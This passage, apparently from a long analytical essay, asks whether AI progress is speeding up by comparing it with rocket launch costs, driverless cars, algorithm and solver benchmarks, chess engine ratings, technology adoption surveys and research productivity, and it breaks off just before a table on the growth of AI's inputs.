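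Most of this fall from more than $10,000 a kilogram came before SpaceX first flew a used booster in March 2017, although many people credit reusable rockets for it. The company may have set its early prices with future reuse in mind. The 22.8-tonne figure is for a rocket whose booster is thrown away. If SpaceX recovers the booster, the load falls to roughly 17 tonnes and the price rises to about $3,600 a kilogram, which is still far below $10,000. NASA reused the same few Space Shuttle orbiters for thirty years, but the whole programme still cost about $1.5 billion per flight, or over $50,000 a kilogram for a full load.

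Private ownership alone doesn't explain the fall, because Boeing and Lockheed Martin were also private companies, and the large American rockets they built in the 2000s stayed expensive. One important difference was the contract. The government had often repaid its contractors' costs and added a fee, so they gained little by saving money. NASA instead paid SpaceX fixed amounts to develop its rocket and capsule and to deliver cargo to the International Space Station, and the company kept whatever it saved. SpaceX also made most of its parts itself. As with the airmail contracts of the 1920s, the government bought a service and left a company to find a cheaper way to provide it.

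Reuse has probably lowered SpaceX's own costs a good deal since 2017, but the advertised price of a launch rose to around $70 million by the mid-2020s. Customers have received little of the saving, except perhaps through a price rise smaller than inflation. SpaceX gets the full benefit when it launches its own Starlink satellites, which make up much of what it sends into orbit. Prices seem to have fallen once and then stayed roughly flat. SpaceX's costs may have kept falling, but outsiders can't measure this well because the company doesn't publish full accounts for each launch.

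### Driverless cars: from one good run to a service

Hall's example of progress in AI was the two desert races for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005. The farthest distance a car drove rose about 18-fold in the nineteen months between them. But this happened before the work moved to industry. A Stanford University team won the second race, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, supplied the $2 million prize. A clear goal and a deadline had made academics concentrate on a machine that worked, which suggests that Hall was right about incentives but that they don't have to come from a company.

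The distance record also couldn't rise further once vehicles had finished the course. A better measure would be how far a car can drive between serious failures, which a race barely measures. A car that fails at random once every 1,000 miles on average has an 88% chance of finishing the race's 131 miles (e^(−0.131)). A fleet of such cars driving two million miles a week would have about 2,000 failures in that time. Traffic and pedestrians, which the desert course didn't have, make the task even harder.

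Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and hired several veterans of the races. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, began a paid service in Phoenix in December 2018, thirteen years after the desert race, and at first kept a human in most of the cars. In 2020 it opened a driverless service to the general public. The service grew quickly only later, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2024 to about 400,000 in early 2026, when Waymo had more than 2,500 cars. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025.

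Driverless rides increased roughly eightfold in under two years, but ride counts measure adoption. The cars may have improved steadily all along and become a product only when failures were rare enough for a company to remove the driver. Large private investment began around 2009, but no commercial service appeared for almost a decade. Anyone who extrapolated from the progress between 2004 and 2005 would have expected driverless cars far too early.

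### When did AI move?

Hall wrote in 2016 as if AI's move into companies was just beginning. In Bayesian Investor's *AI Phase Change* (2016), Peter McCluskey thought Hall was describing something that had happened about ten years earlier. The change was gradual, so employment figures don't settle the date. A study summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States through census and publication records. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. They began leaving universities more often around 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models.

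New graduates moved toward industry more sharply. Eastwood reports in *Study*, a 2023 MIT article, that about 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Industry also produced the largest AI models 96% of the time. It had hired eight times as many researchers since 2006, while the number at universities stayed about the same. Even so, there was no clean break between an academic period and an industrial one. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a sociological history of the field, describes the interests of universities and companies as closely entangled for a long time.

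The move did change what researchers produced, as Hall expected. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, those who left universities for good published 65% fewer papers a year and took out 530% more patents. Neither count measures how fast AI was improving. A researcher who stops publishing may be doing more useful work or less, and companies patent partly to protect themselves from competitors.

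One measure of AI capability did start improving faster at about the time industry money arrived. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at what was in each photograph. The best error rate was 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011, 15% in 2012 and under 4% in 2015. Errors therefore fell by less than 10% in the first year and by almost 40% a year after that. But the 2012 breakthrough came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, and Google bought the group's start-up and hired Hinton and two of his students the following year. This order matches the first half of Hall's story, in which money arrives after a machine visibly works. Companies won the contest in 2014 and 2015 and may have kept up the faster pace, but they didn't start it. This is also a single test, with only one year of change before the pace increased.

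The broader measures of AI can't show whether progress sped up when the work moved from universities to companies, because they hardly cover the years before the move. METR's time horizons begin with models from 2019, and Epoch AI first looked for a speed-up in scores from late 2021 onwards. Progress on those measures sped up in 2024, but by then the move was mostly over and companies were building nearly all of the largest models. The companies' growing spending may have contributed to that speed-up.

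## What do older software fields show?

Older software resembles AI more closely than aircraft or solar panels do, because its progress comes from both better algorithms (the methods a program follows) and faster computers. Programs don't wear out, so researchers can run one from 2001 on a computer from 2020 to see how much of the progress came from each source, an experiment few other industries allow.

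### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records of how fast software had improved and tried to separate out the gains that came from hardware.

| Domain | What improved | Pace | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions) | Time to solve contest problems | 12–29% less a year, 2007–11 (her summary gives 5–15%) | Nearly all |
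| Games | Strength at chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone in Go | About half |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 more a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Effective computing speed | Exponential growth | About half |
| Optimisation | Time to solve planning problems | Some programs doubled in speed every year | All |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, translation and vision | Shrinking gains in percentage points, but some vision tasks had sped up | Not separated |

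Overall, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. She treated the physics and optimisation figures as optimistic because they came from people who had picked examples of rapid progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a later experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that supports her estimate. They ran satisfiability programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

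The satisfiability contests also show that a short record can suggest acceleration. On industrial and hand-crafted problems, the improvement rate was 15% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 56% a year from 2009 to 2011. Measured in doublings, progress was just over three times as fast in the second period, enough to meet METR's definition of rapid acceleration. The 2011 contest used newer computers, though Grace doubted that they could explain the whole difference. The second period also had harder problems, on which performance tends to improve faster, but progress sped up on both easy and hard problems. Two intervals are too few to distinguish a new trend from two unusually good years.

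### Most algorithms barely improve

Grace's domains were ones where people had cared enough to keep records. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses a broader sample. It covers every problem discussed in a set of 57 textbooks and traces the algorithms for each through more than 1,137 research papers. The result is 113 families of algorithms, one of which contains 18 ways of sorting a list by comparing its items.

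The researchers measured how the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, n. For a thousand items, an algorithm that needs about n² steps takes a million, while one that needs n log n takes about ten thousand. The better algorithm is therefore 100 times as fast for a thousand items, and it is 50,000 times as fast for a million. The rate at which an algorithm improves therefore depends on the size of its users' problems.

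| Items in the problem | Median improvement rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Families varied widely around these medians. Just under half hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an impractically slow method with a practical one. Progress also came in rare, large steps. For one way of arranging data for fast searching, the known methods needed exponentially many steps until 1971. That year, Donald Knuth cut the number to about n³ for n items, and two other researchers cut it to n log n with a method that is still the best exact one known.

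Progress across all algorithm families has slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have reached their mathematical limit, the easier ideas may already have been found, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. The last possibility limits the comparison with AI, because the study covers only exact algorithms and neural networks give approximate answers.

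Grace, by contrast, found fairly smooth progress. The two findings are compatible because she mostly followed whole programs, which combine many algorithms, and averaged over many problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same explanation for the smooth record of optimisation software. Epoch's index also averages over many benchmarks, so its straight lines could hide jumpy progress on particular tasks.

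### Optimisation solvers from 2001 to 2020

Companies use optimisation solvers to find, for example, the cheapest schedule that meets a list of constraints. Mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, are much harder than linear problems, in which quantities can take any value. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer and took the fastest result from each period. To measure the hardware separately, they ran old programs on an old 870 MHz Pentium III computer.

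| Gain over twenty years | Linear problems | Mixed-integer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20-fold (16% a year) | 20-fold (16% a year) |
| Algorithms | 9-fold (12% a year) | 50-fold (22% a year) |
| Both | 180-fold (30% a year) | 1,000-fold (41% a year) |

The algorithm figures cover only problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day. For mixed-integer problems, that was 105 out of 339. In the newest collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems, while the new ones typically solved them in under two minutes, so the speed-up on those problems is unknown. Koch and colleagues showed that the average speed-up could range from 37-fold to 8,125-fold depending on the time limit and the penalty for failing to finish. Excluding problems the old solvers couldn't finish may make the figures too low, but there are also reasons to suspect they are too high. Developers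 had tuned the newer solvers on these collections, and Berthold works for the company that sells one of them.

Progress seems to have been faster before 2001. An earlier study cited by Koch and colleagues found that between 1987 and 2001, hardware and algorithms each sped up the solving of linear problems about a thousandfold, or roughly 64% a year. Both rates then fell below 20%. On mixed-integer problems, the leading solver, CPLEX, improved by about 64% a year from 1997 to 2002 and 17% a year over the next decade. These studies used different problems, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* instead describes 21 years of steady gains, but it notes that the benchmark's designer headed a company selling a solver and had a reason to show large gains.

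Algorithms may have slowed along with hardware because they depend on it. Robin Hanson suggested in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that programmers always have plenty of promising ideas but can test most of them only when computers get faster. He predicted that methods that work one step at a time would suffer as single processors improved more slowly, but methods that split work among many processors would not. The solvers fit the first half of this prediction. As of 2020 none of the leading ones used graphics chips, which work in parallel, although *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that newer ones have begun to. AI training relies on those chips, so on Hanson's account rapid growth in computing power should also have sped up AI's algorithms. But solvers could equally have slowed because their developers had already found the best ideas.

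### Computer chess

Chess programs have the longest continuous record of any kind of AI, in a unit called the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The formula has the same shape as the one behind Epoch's index, and like that index it measures odds on particular tests and not general capability.

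Grace quotes a 1994 estimate that the best chess programs had gained about 40 rating points a year since 1960. From 1984, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another, and the table shows its top-rated program at the end of each year.

| Period | Best rating | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–95 | 1827 to 2306 | 48 |
| 1995–2007 | 2306 to 2935 | 52 |
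| 2007–08 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
| 2008–13 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 |
| 2013–20 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 |
| 2020–23 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

The top chess program's rating rose by an average of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2020, which raises the odds against a fixed opponent by about a third every year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable departure from the trend up to 2018, a jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress. That year the association that rates the programs moved to faster computers, which added about 120 points to the average program, just as a much stronger program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The top rating then stayed flat for five years, and by 2013 it was back on the old trend. An observer could therefore have reported a dramatic acceleration in 2008 and the end of progress in 2012.

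Chess programs' ratings rose steadily as hardware kept doubling in power, even though each doubling added fewer points than the last. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a leading program of 2016, played against copies of itself with half the thinking time. Halving the number of positions it searched per move lowered its rating by 14 points when it started from about 17 million, and by 335 points when it started from 8,500. Better software made up for much of the shrinking gain from hardware. By the experiment's estimate, Stockfish 8 could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1997 home computer, whereas actual home programs did not reach his level until about 2006.

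### Did neural networks change the slope?

Until 2020, the chess engine Stockfish judged positions with rules that experts had written by hand. Version 12, released that September, added a small neural network that its developers had trained on millions of positions (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE evaluation*). Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the gain at about 130 Elo points. The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives ratings from before and after the change at three speeds of play.

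| Stockfish versions | Fast games | Slower games | Slowest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 (Feb 2018–Jan 2020) | 38 a year | 48 a year | 22 a year |
| 11 to 12 (Jan–Sept 2020) | 168 in all | 105 in all | 90 in all |
| 12 to 15 (Sept 2020–April 2022) | 83 a year | 72 a year | 42 a year |
| 15 to 18 (April 2022–Jan 2026) | 24 a year | 6 a year | 17 a year |

On these figures, neural networks brought a jump, then about a year and a half of fast progress, and then a slower pace than before. DNA sequencing followed the same pattern after 2007, on a larger scale.

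But draws make the last row unreliable. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins four of every five games that have a winner. If they never draw, it scores 80% and leads by 241 rating points. If they draw 90% of their games, it scores 53% and leads by only 21. Strong programs seldom lose from a normal starting position, and they make even fewer mistakes with more time per move. Draws therefore compress the ratings of the top programs, most of all in slow games.

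The developers' own tests have the opposite problem. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* warns that playing a program against its own older versions inflates the gain. The developers report gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 each for Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18, and 44 for Stockfish 19. The first three add up to 142 points, compared with 92 in the index's fast games and 22 in its slower ones. Even by the developers' measure, progress fell from about 80 points a year in the five years before Stockfish 14 to about 37 a year between versions 15 and 18.

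A measure that holds quality fixed avoids the problem with draws. Stockfish's developers say version 17 needs at most a sixth of the time version 14 needed for analysis of roughly the same quality. That is an improvement of at least 76% a year between 2021 and 2024, while the rating in slower games rose by only 19 points a year. So the software may still be improving quickly in ways ratings can no longer show. Go might have been a better test of neural networks, but Grace's record of it stops in 2013, three years before AlphaGo, which was built on neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

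### How fast do AI's own algorithms improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models much as Koch and colleagues did for solvers, by the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests. The computing power needed halved about every eight months, according to the summary quoted in a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, so efficiency rose between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The paper finds that algorithmic gains in other software fields have often been worth a doubling of computing power every one to two years. Progress in language models is probably faster than that, but at the slow end of the interval it would be fairly ordinary. A single average for 2012–23 also can't show whether the pace changed.

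Other ways of counting give much higher figures, such as the eightfold and seventyfold yearly reductions in model size at a given score on Epoch's index. Those figures reflect the compute needed to run a model, which can fall faster than the compute needed to train one. Developers can train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, or train it on a larger model's answers, using more compute up front so that every later use takes less.

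Even estimates of training efficiency depend on the size of the model, just as Sherry and Thompson's rates depend on the size of the problem. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed to train a small model but cuts the compute needed for a very large one by 90%. Researchers will report a twofold gain if they test it on small models and a tenfold gain if they test it on very large ones. If budgets then grow, more developers will train models at the size where the design helps most, and measured algorithmic progress will speed up even if no one has a new idea.

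It is also hard to divide credit for progress among individual improvements. Koch and colleagues found that improvements to solvers often work better together, since one step that simplifies a problem lets the next simplify it further. In other cases, when they switched one feature off, the others made up for part of the loss. Adding up the separate effects can therefore give a total well above or below the true one. It may be similarly hard to separate the effects of algorithms and computing power, if a method helps only developers who can afford to use it on a large scale.

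Progress is hardest to measure for abilities that older methods never reached. Estimating how much computing power a 2012 method would need to match a current model requires extrapolating far beyond anything anyone has trained, and small changes in the assumed curve can change the answer enormously. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* avoids this by measuring progress only after a program has reached a chosen standard, the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition program with which Hinton's group won the 2012 contest. The result is more reliable, but it leaves out the progress made when something first becomes possible, which Koch and colleagues considered the greatest progress their solvers had made.

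## Is AI being adopted faster than earlier technologies?

Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, has probably reached more Americans in its first few years than the personal computer or the internet did. How much faster it spread depends on which launch dates people choose and what they count as use. Fast adoption is weak evidence that the technology itself is improving faster.

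### Use can grow while the software stays the same

Hypertext boomed in the early 1990s because distribution had become cheap, while the software barely changed. Peter McCluskey explained on Bayesian Investor that a hypertext system had once needed a big company to pay for hardware and marketing. With the internet, a programmer could solve the same problem by giving away a small amount of code.

Network effects are much less direct for AI than for the web, though one of his readers suggested in reply that AI might benefit from them in a similar way. On the web, n pages allow n(n − 1) possible links from one page to another, so ten times as many pages allow about a hundred times as many links. A language model doesn't get better at mathematics when another person opens an account, but more users do bring developers money and data, which can help them build better models later.

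Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, tested whether faster-improving technologies spread faster. They took 18 products, from tractors to DVD players, and matched each with the improvement rate of its main technology, such as electric motors for washing machines. They then fitted

ln S = m + αN + βC + γk

where S is the speed of adoption in percentage points a year, N marks products sold to farms or hospitals, C marks expensive household products, and k is the improvement rate in per cent. Until a product reached 10% of its market, γ was about 0.021, so a technology whose rate was ten points higher spread about 24% faster. The link weakened as products became common. Between 30% and 50% of the market, it was no longer statistically significant.

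Individual products strayed far from this pattern. The table converts some of Woo and Magee's figures for American households into years.

| Product | On sale from | Years to reach 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | k of main technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 1912 | 50 | 35 | 2.9% |
| Refrigerator | 1918 | 13 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 11 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Internet | 1989 | 6 | 6 | 35.9% |
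| DVD player | 1997 | 3 | 4 | 27.2% |

The DVD player reached half of American homes in seven years, while the personal computer took 25, even though computer chips were improving faster than optical discs. DVD players were cheap and did a familiar job better. Refrigerators and dishwashers used the same motors, yet refrigerators took 13 years to reach a tenth of homes and dishwashers took 50. Fast adoption of AI is therefore only weak evidence that AI is improving quickly, and even weaker evidence that its progress is accelerating.

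Woo and Magee also found no sign that technologies improve more slowly once most buyers have them. However, they compared the period up to 10% adoption with the period up to 50%. The second period includes the first, so their test could easily miss a slowdown. CT scanners had a k of 181% until 1976 and 85% over the whole period to 1985, which implies very roughly 30% after 1976.

### Generative AI, the computer and the internet

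The best-known comparison copies questions from the Current Population Survey, a large official survey of American households. In October 1984, that survey began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked workers whether they used generative AI for their job, after defining the term and naming a few products. Their two main rounds, in August and November 2024, reached more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 through an online panel.

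People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, so the researchers checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of working-age adults had used ChatGPT, and the researchers' online survey found 29% some months later.

Bick and colleagues measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. For computers this was the IBM PC in August 1981, for the internet its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and for generative AI the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After two years, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, about the same as the 25% who used computers after three years. About 40% of adults used generative AI for any purpose after two years, twice the internet's share at the same point. Generative AI's lead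 over computers came from use outside work, which was 34% for AI and 5% for computers.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), the published version of the paper, describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, while the draft described it as equally fast. The estimate of overall use in late 2024 rose from about 40% in the draft to 45% in the published version. Current estimates come from two quarterly series by the same researchers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the latest figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which they also run.

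| Quarter | Any use, adults 18–64 | For work, employed adults |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

Adoption of generative AI has slowed. The share of adults using it rose from almost zero to 45% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then by only 17 percentage points in the next 21 months. An S-shaped curve heading for 100% is steepest at 50%, so adoption should have risen fastest in the second period. Meanwhile, the best models improved faster after the spring of 2024 than before it, according to Epoch AI's index. Anyone judging technical progress by adoption over these years would therefore have concluded that it was slowing down when it was speeding up.

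The drop in work use in August 2026 is harder to interpret. If that round was about as large as the earlier ones, a fall of almost five points is unlikely to be due to random sampling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* mentions a survey by Hartley and colleagues that also found a decrease in use at work. But the pollster Gallup found slightly more daily use in August than in the spring. Some workers may have stopped using the tools, or the online panel may have included a different mix of people that month.

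### Changing the start date, or the question

According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took. It passed that level in the spring of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so computers would have taken about ten and a half years. Other starting dates are defensible. The Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale in 1977, as Bick and colleagues mention, and OpenAI began offering developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020.

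| Computers start in | Generative AI starts in | AI's speed relative to computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2022 | 3 times as fast |
| 1977 | 2022 | About 4 times |
| 1981 | 2020 | Just under 2 times |

The choice of starting date can reverse the ranking for the early years. If generative AI is dated from 2020, the share of the workforce using it had grown by about 7.5 percentage points a year by late 2024, slightly less than the 8 points a year for computers between 1981 and 1984. The internet's date matters just as much. Bick and colleagues, who chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, start the internet in 1995, two years before it reached a 20% share. Woo and Magee start it in 1989, eight years before it reached that share.

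One flaw in the comparison makes AI's lead look too small. The 1984 question asked about computers in general, so the 25% probably included people who worked at terminals connected to larger machines, which offices had used long before 1981.

The definition of use makes a bigger difference. The figures in the next table are all for the United States in spring 2026. The weekly figure comes from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the daily figure from the Gallup survey reported in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and the share of hours from Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026).

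| What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
| Workers who use AI every day | 15% |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% |

By August the last figure had fallen to 5.3%. Exame also reports that ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, analysed 443 million hours of work at 1,111 organisations and found that more than half of the AI users spent under 1% of their hours in AI tools. ActivTrak's clients may be unusual, but its figures don't depend on workers' memories.

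Nobody can make the same comparison for 1984, because the questions asked then about computers at work didn't cover hours of use. A secretary may have used a word processor for most of the day, but she counts as one user, just like someone who now asks a chatbot one question a week. People also had to pay for a computer before they knew whether it was useful. Bick and colleagues accept that equal adoption at work needn't mean equal benefits, since people will try a free tool even when they expect little from it.

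The same problem affects more dramatic claims, such as comparisons with television, because a family had to buy a television set, while most people can open a chatbot on a phone they already own. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports that around the end of 2025, 64% of American adults had used AI within the past month. The company puts this at about twice the pace of television in the 1950s and four times that of mobile phones in the 1990s.

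### Firms and revenue

Surveys of firms give lower figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of American firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. The Bureau's figure for February 2024 was 5.4%, so adoption seems to have more than tripled in under two years, but part of that rise comes from a change in the survey question. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function. Allen's growth rate of 68% for the year to September 2025 is a safer figure because it predates the change.

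According to TechInformed, a survey of senior managers by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. This can be true even if only 18% of firms have adopted it. Suppose a town has one firm with 1,000 employees that uses AI, and nine firms with ten employees each that don't. Only 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but they employ 92% of the workers. Managers and workers may also give different answers, because a worker may use a chatbot without telling anyone, and a manager may report a system that few of the staff use.

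Another way to compare adoption is to set AI companies' revenue against that of earlier firms that grew quickly. Unlike a count of free users, revenue shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it. But it depends on price and on how much each customer uses, as well as on the number of customers. If a company doubles its customers and halves its price, and each customer uses the same amount, its revenue stays flat even though adoption has doubled.

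The result also depends on which firms are compared. AI companies' growth looks less exceptional beside Moderna's than beside that of other software companies. Moderna's revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021 because governments bought its Covid vaccine, then fell below $7 billion in 2023. That growth came from sudden demand for one product rather than from a lasting rise in the pace of vaccine research.

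### Why electricity took decades

The economist Paul David made electric motors the standard example of slow adoption. A nineteenth-century factory typically had one steam engine, which turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that electric power usually wasted less energy than belts and also allowed a more flexible layout. With a motor on every machine, owners could arrange the machines to suit the work.

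That required new buildings, trained electricians and managers who knew how to use the new layout, while the old factories still worked well enough to keep. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, by David's figures, and took about two more decades to reach half. The effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after electrification began, according to a summary of his work in 24 часа's *Парадоксът на 2026*.

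The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long countries took to adopt a technology after its invention, using data on 15 technologies and 166 countries. The average delay was 45 years, though it was shorter for newer technologies.

AI has spread between countries much faster than earlier technologies did. InfoCom's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reports that 44% of euro area workers in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026, slightly above the American figure for the spring. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, and 24 часа cites official EU statistics that put AI use at work at only about 15% in 2025. Even so, Europe is at most a few years behind the United States.

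Reorganising the work seems to be going more slowly. Gallup concluded that for most workers AI makes existing ways of working more productive without reinventing them. That sounds like the factory with one big motor. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the researchers behind the American tracker, calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, so some of the delay is the time people need to learn.

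### Can software avoid the old delays?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects without needing a special theory. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains the three stages in their argument. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion. Inventions can arrive faster while diffusion keeps its old pace, because diffusion depends on how quickly people retrain, firms reorganise and institutions change their rules. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

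For example, one common method of scoring jobs by how much AI could help predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but Equitable Growth's figure is 16.8%. The column links such gaps to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which remain even when a model gets better at mathematics.

The best reply is that AI is software and arrives over networks that already exist. Electricity needed power stations, cables and motors, and people had to buy computers one at a time. By 2022, about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access, so most of them could try ChatGPT on the day it came out. Later improvements reach users even more easily, because an AI company can replace the model behind its product overnight for every customer, while a factory owner in 1900 who wanted a better motor had to buy and install one. A sufficiently capable system might also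 fit into a firm as a new employee does, by following instructions in plain language, which would leave the firm with less to redesign. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

This reply explains very well why 62% of adults had used generative AI within four years, but less well why only about 6% of working hours involved it. In the European survey, users who weren't getting more done most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting AI's work. Better models could shorten that time, which is probably the main way technical progress could speed up diffusion. But users can't safely stop checking until they have seen for themselves that errors have become rare, and in medicine or law that may take years of experience.

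Hours of use may also become a poor measure of diffusion as AI improves. A worker might spend an hour a day drafting reports with a chatbot. If an AI system later writes the same reports overnight and the worker spends ten minutes approving them, the measured hours fall by more than 80%, even though the firm relies on AI far more.

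## Can research effort and self-improvement explain a speed-up?

A technology's improvement rate can stay steady while the effort behind it grows. If the technology still improves by 40% a year but now takes ten times as many engineers, each engineer achieves a tenth as much as before. A rise in the improvement rate may only reflect more spending on research. AI progress could also speed up because AI can now do some of the research that improves it.

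### More researchers for the same progress

Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they put the fall in research productivity at 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For cancer and heart disease, where they measured progress by falling death rates, the decline was similar to that for crops.

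These cases have unusually good data and may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined the accounts of American companies. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of them, by about 10% a year on average. They also considered whether inventors keep up the overall pace of improvement by creating new kinds of product, even as each product gets harder to improve. Data for the whole American economy don't support that idea. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet the economy's efficiency now improves at little more than half its earlier rate.

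Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the word "harder" in the paper's title. Chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the next doubling will add 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so it would not be surprising if that took 25 times as many people. The criticism of the title is fair, but an industry that wants the same percentage gain every year has still usually had to keep hiring.

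Drug companies increased their spending enormously without even getting steady percentage gains in output. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950, according to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. By 2010 it had fallen roughly a hundredfold. They named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Scannell explains in a later essay, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, that the number of approvals itself never fell. It stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 and has roughly doubled since, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases.

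Over the same decades, DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals and other research tools became far cheaper or more powerful. Scannell argues that they mostly sped up steps that weren't holding the industry back. Testing 100 times as many chemicals helps little if tests on cells or animals are bad at predicting what will work in people. Animal tests were good at predicting which antibiotics would work, so companies found those drugs long ago. Cheap copies of successful older drugs now make up over 90% of American prescriptions, which leaves companies working on diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the tests are poor.

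### How fast AI's inputs have grown

The research effort behind chips grew by about 7% a year, while AI's inputs have multiplied several-fold every year. The first three rows of the table show booms that Epoch AI compared in 2024 with the growth of training compute, the computing used to train a model. The figures for AI before 2010 come from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the later ones.

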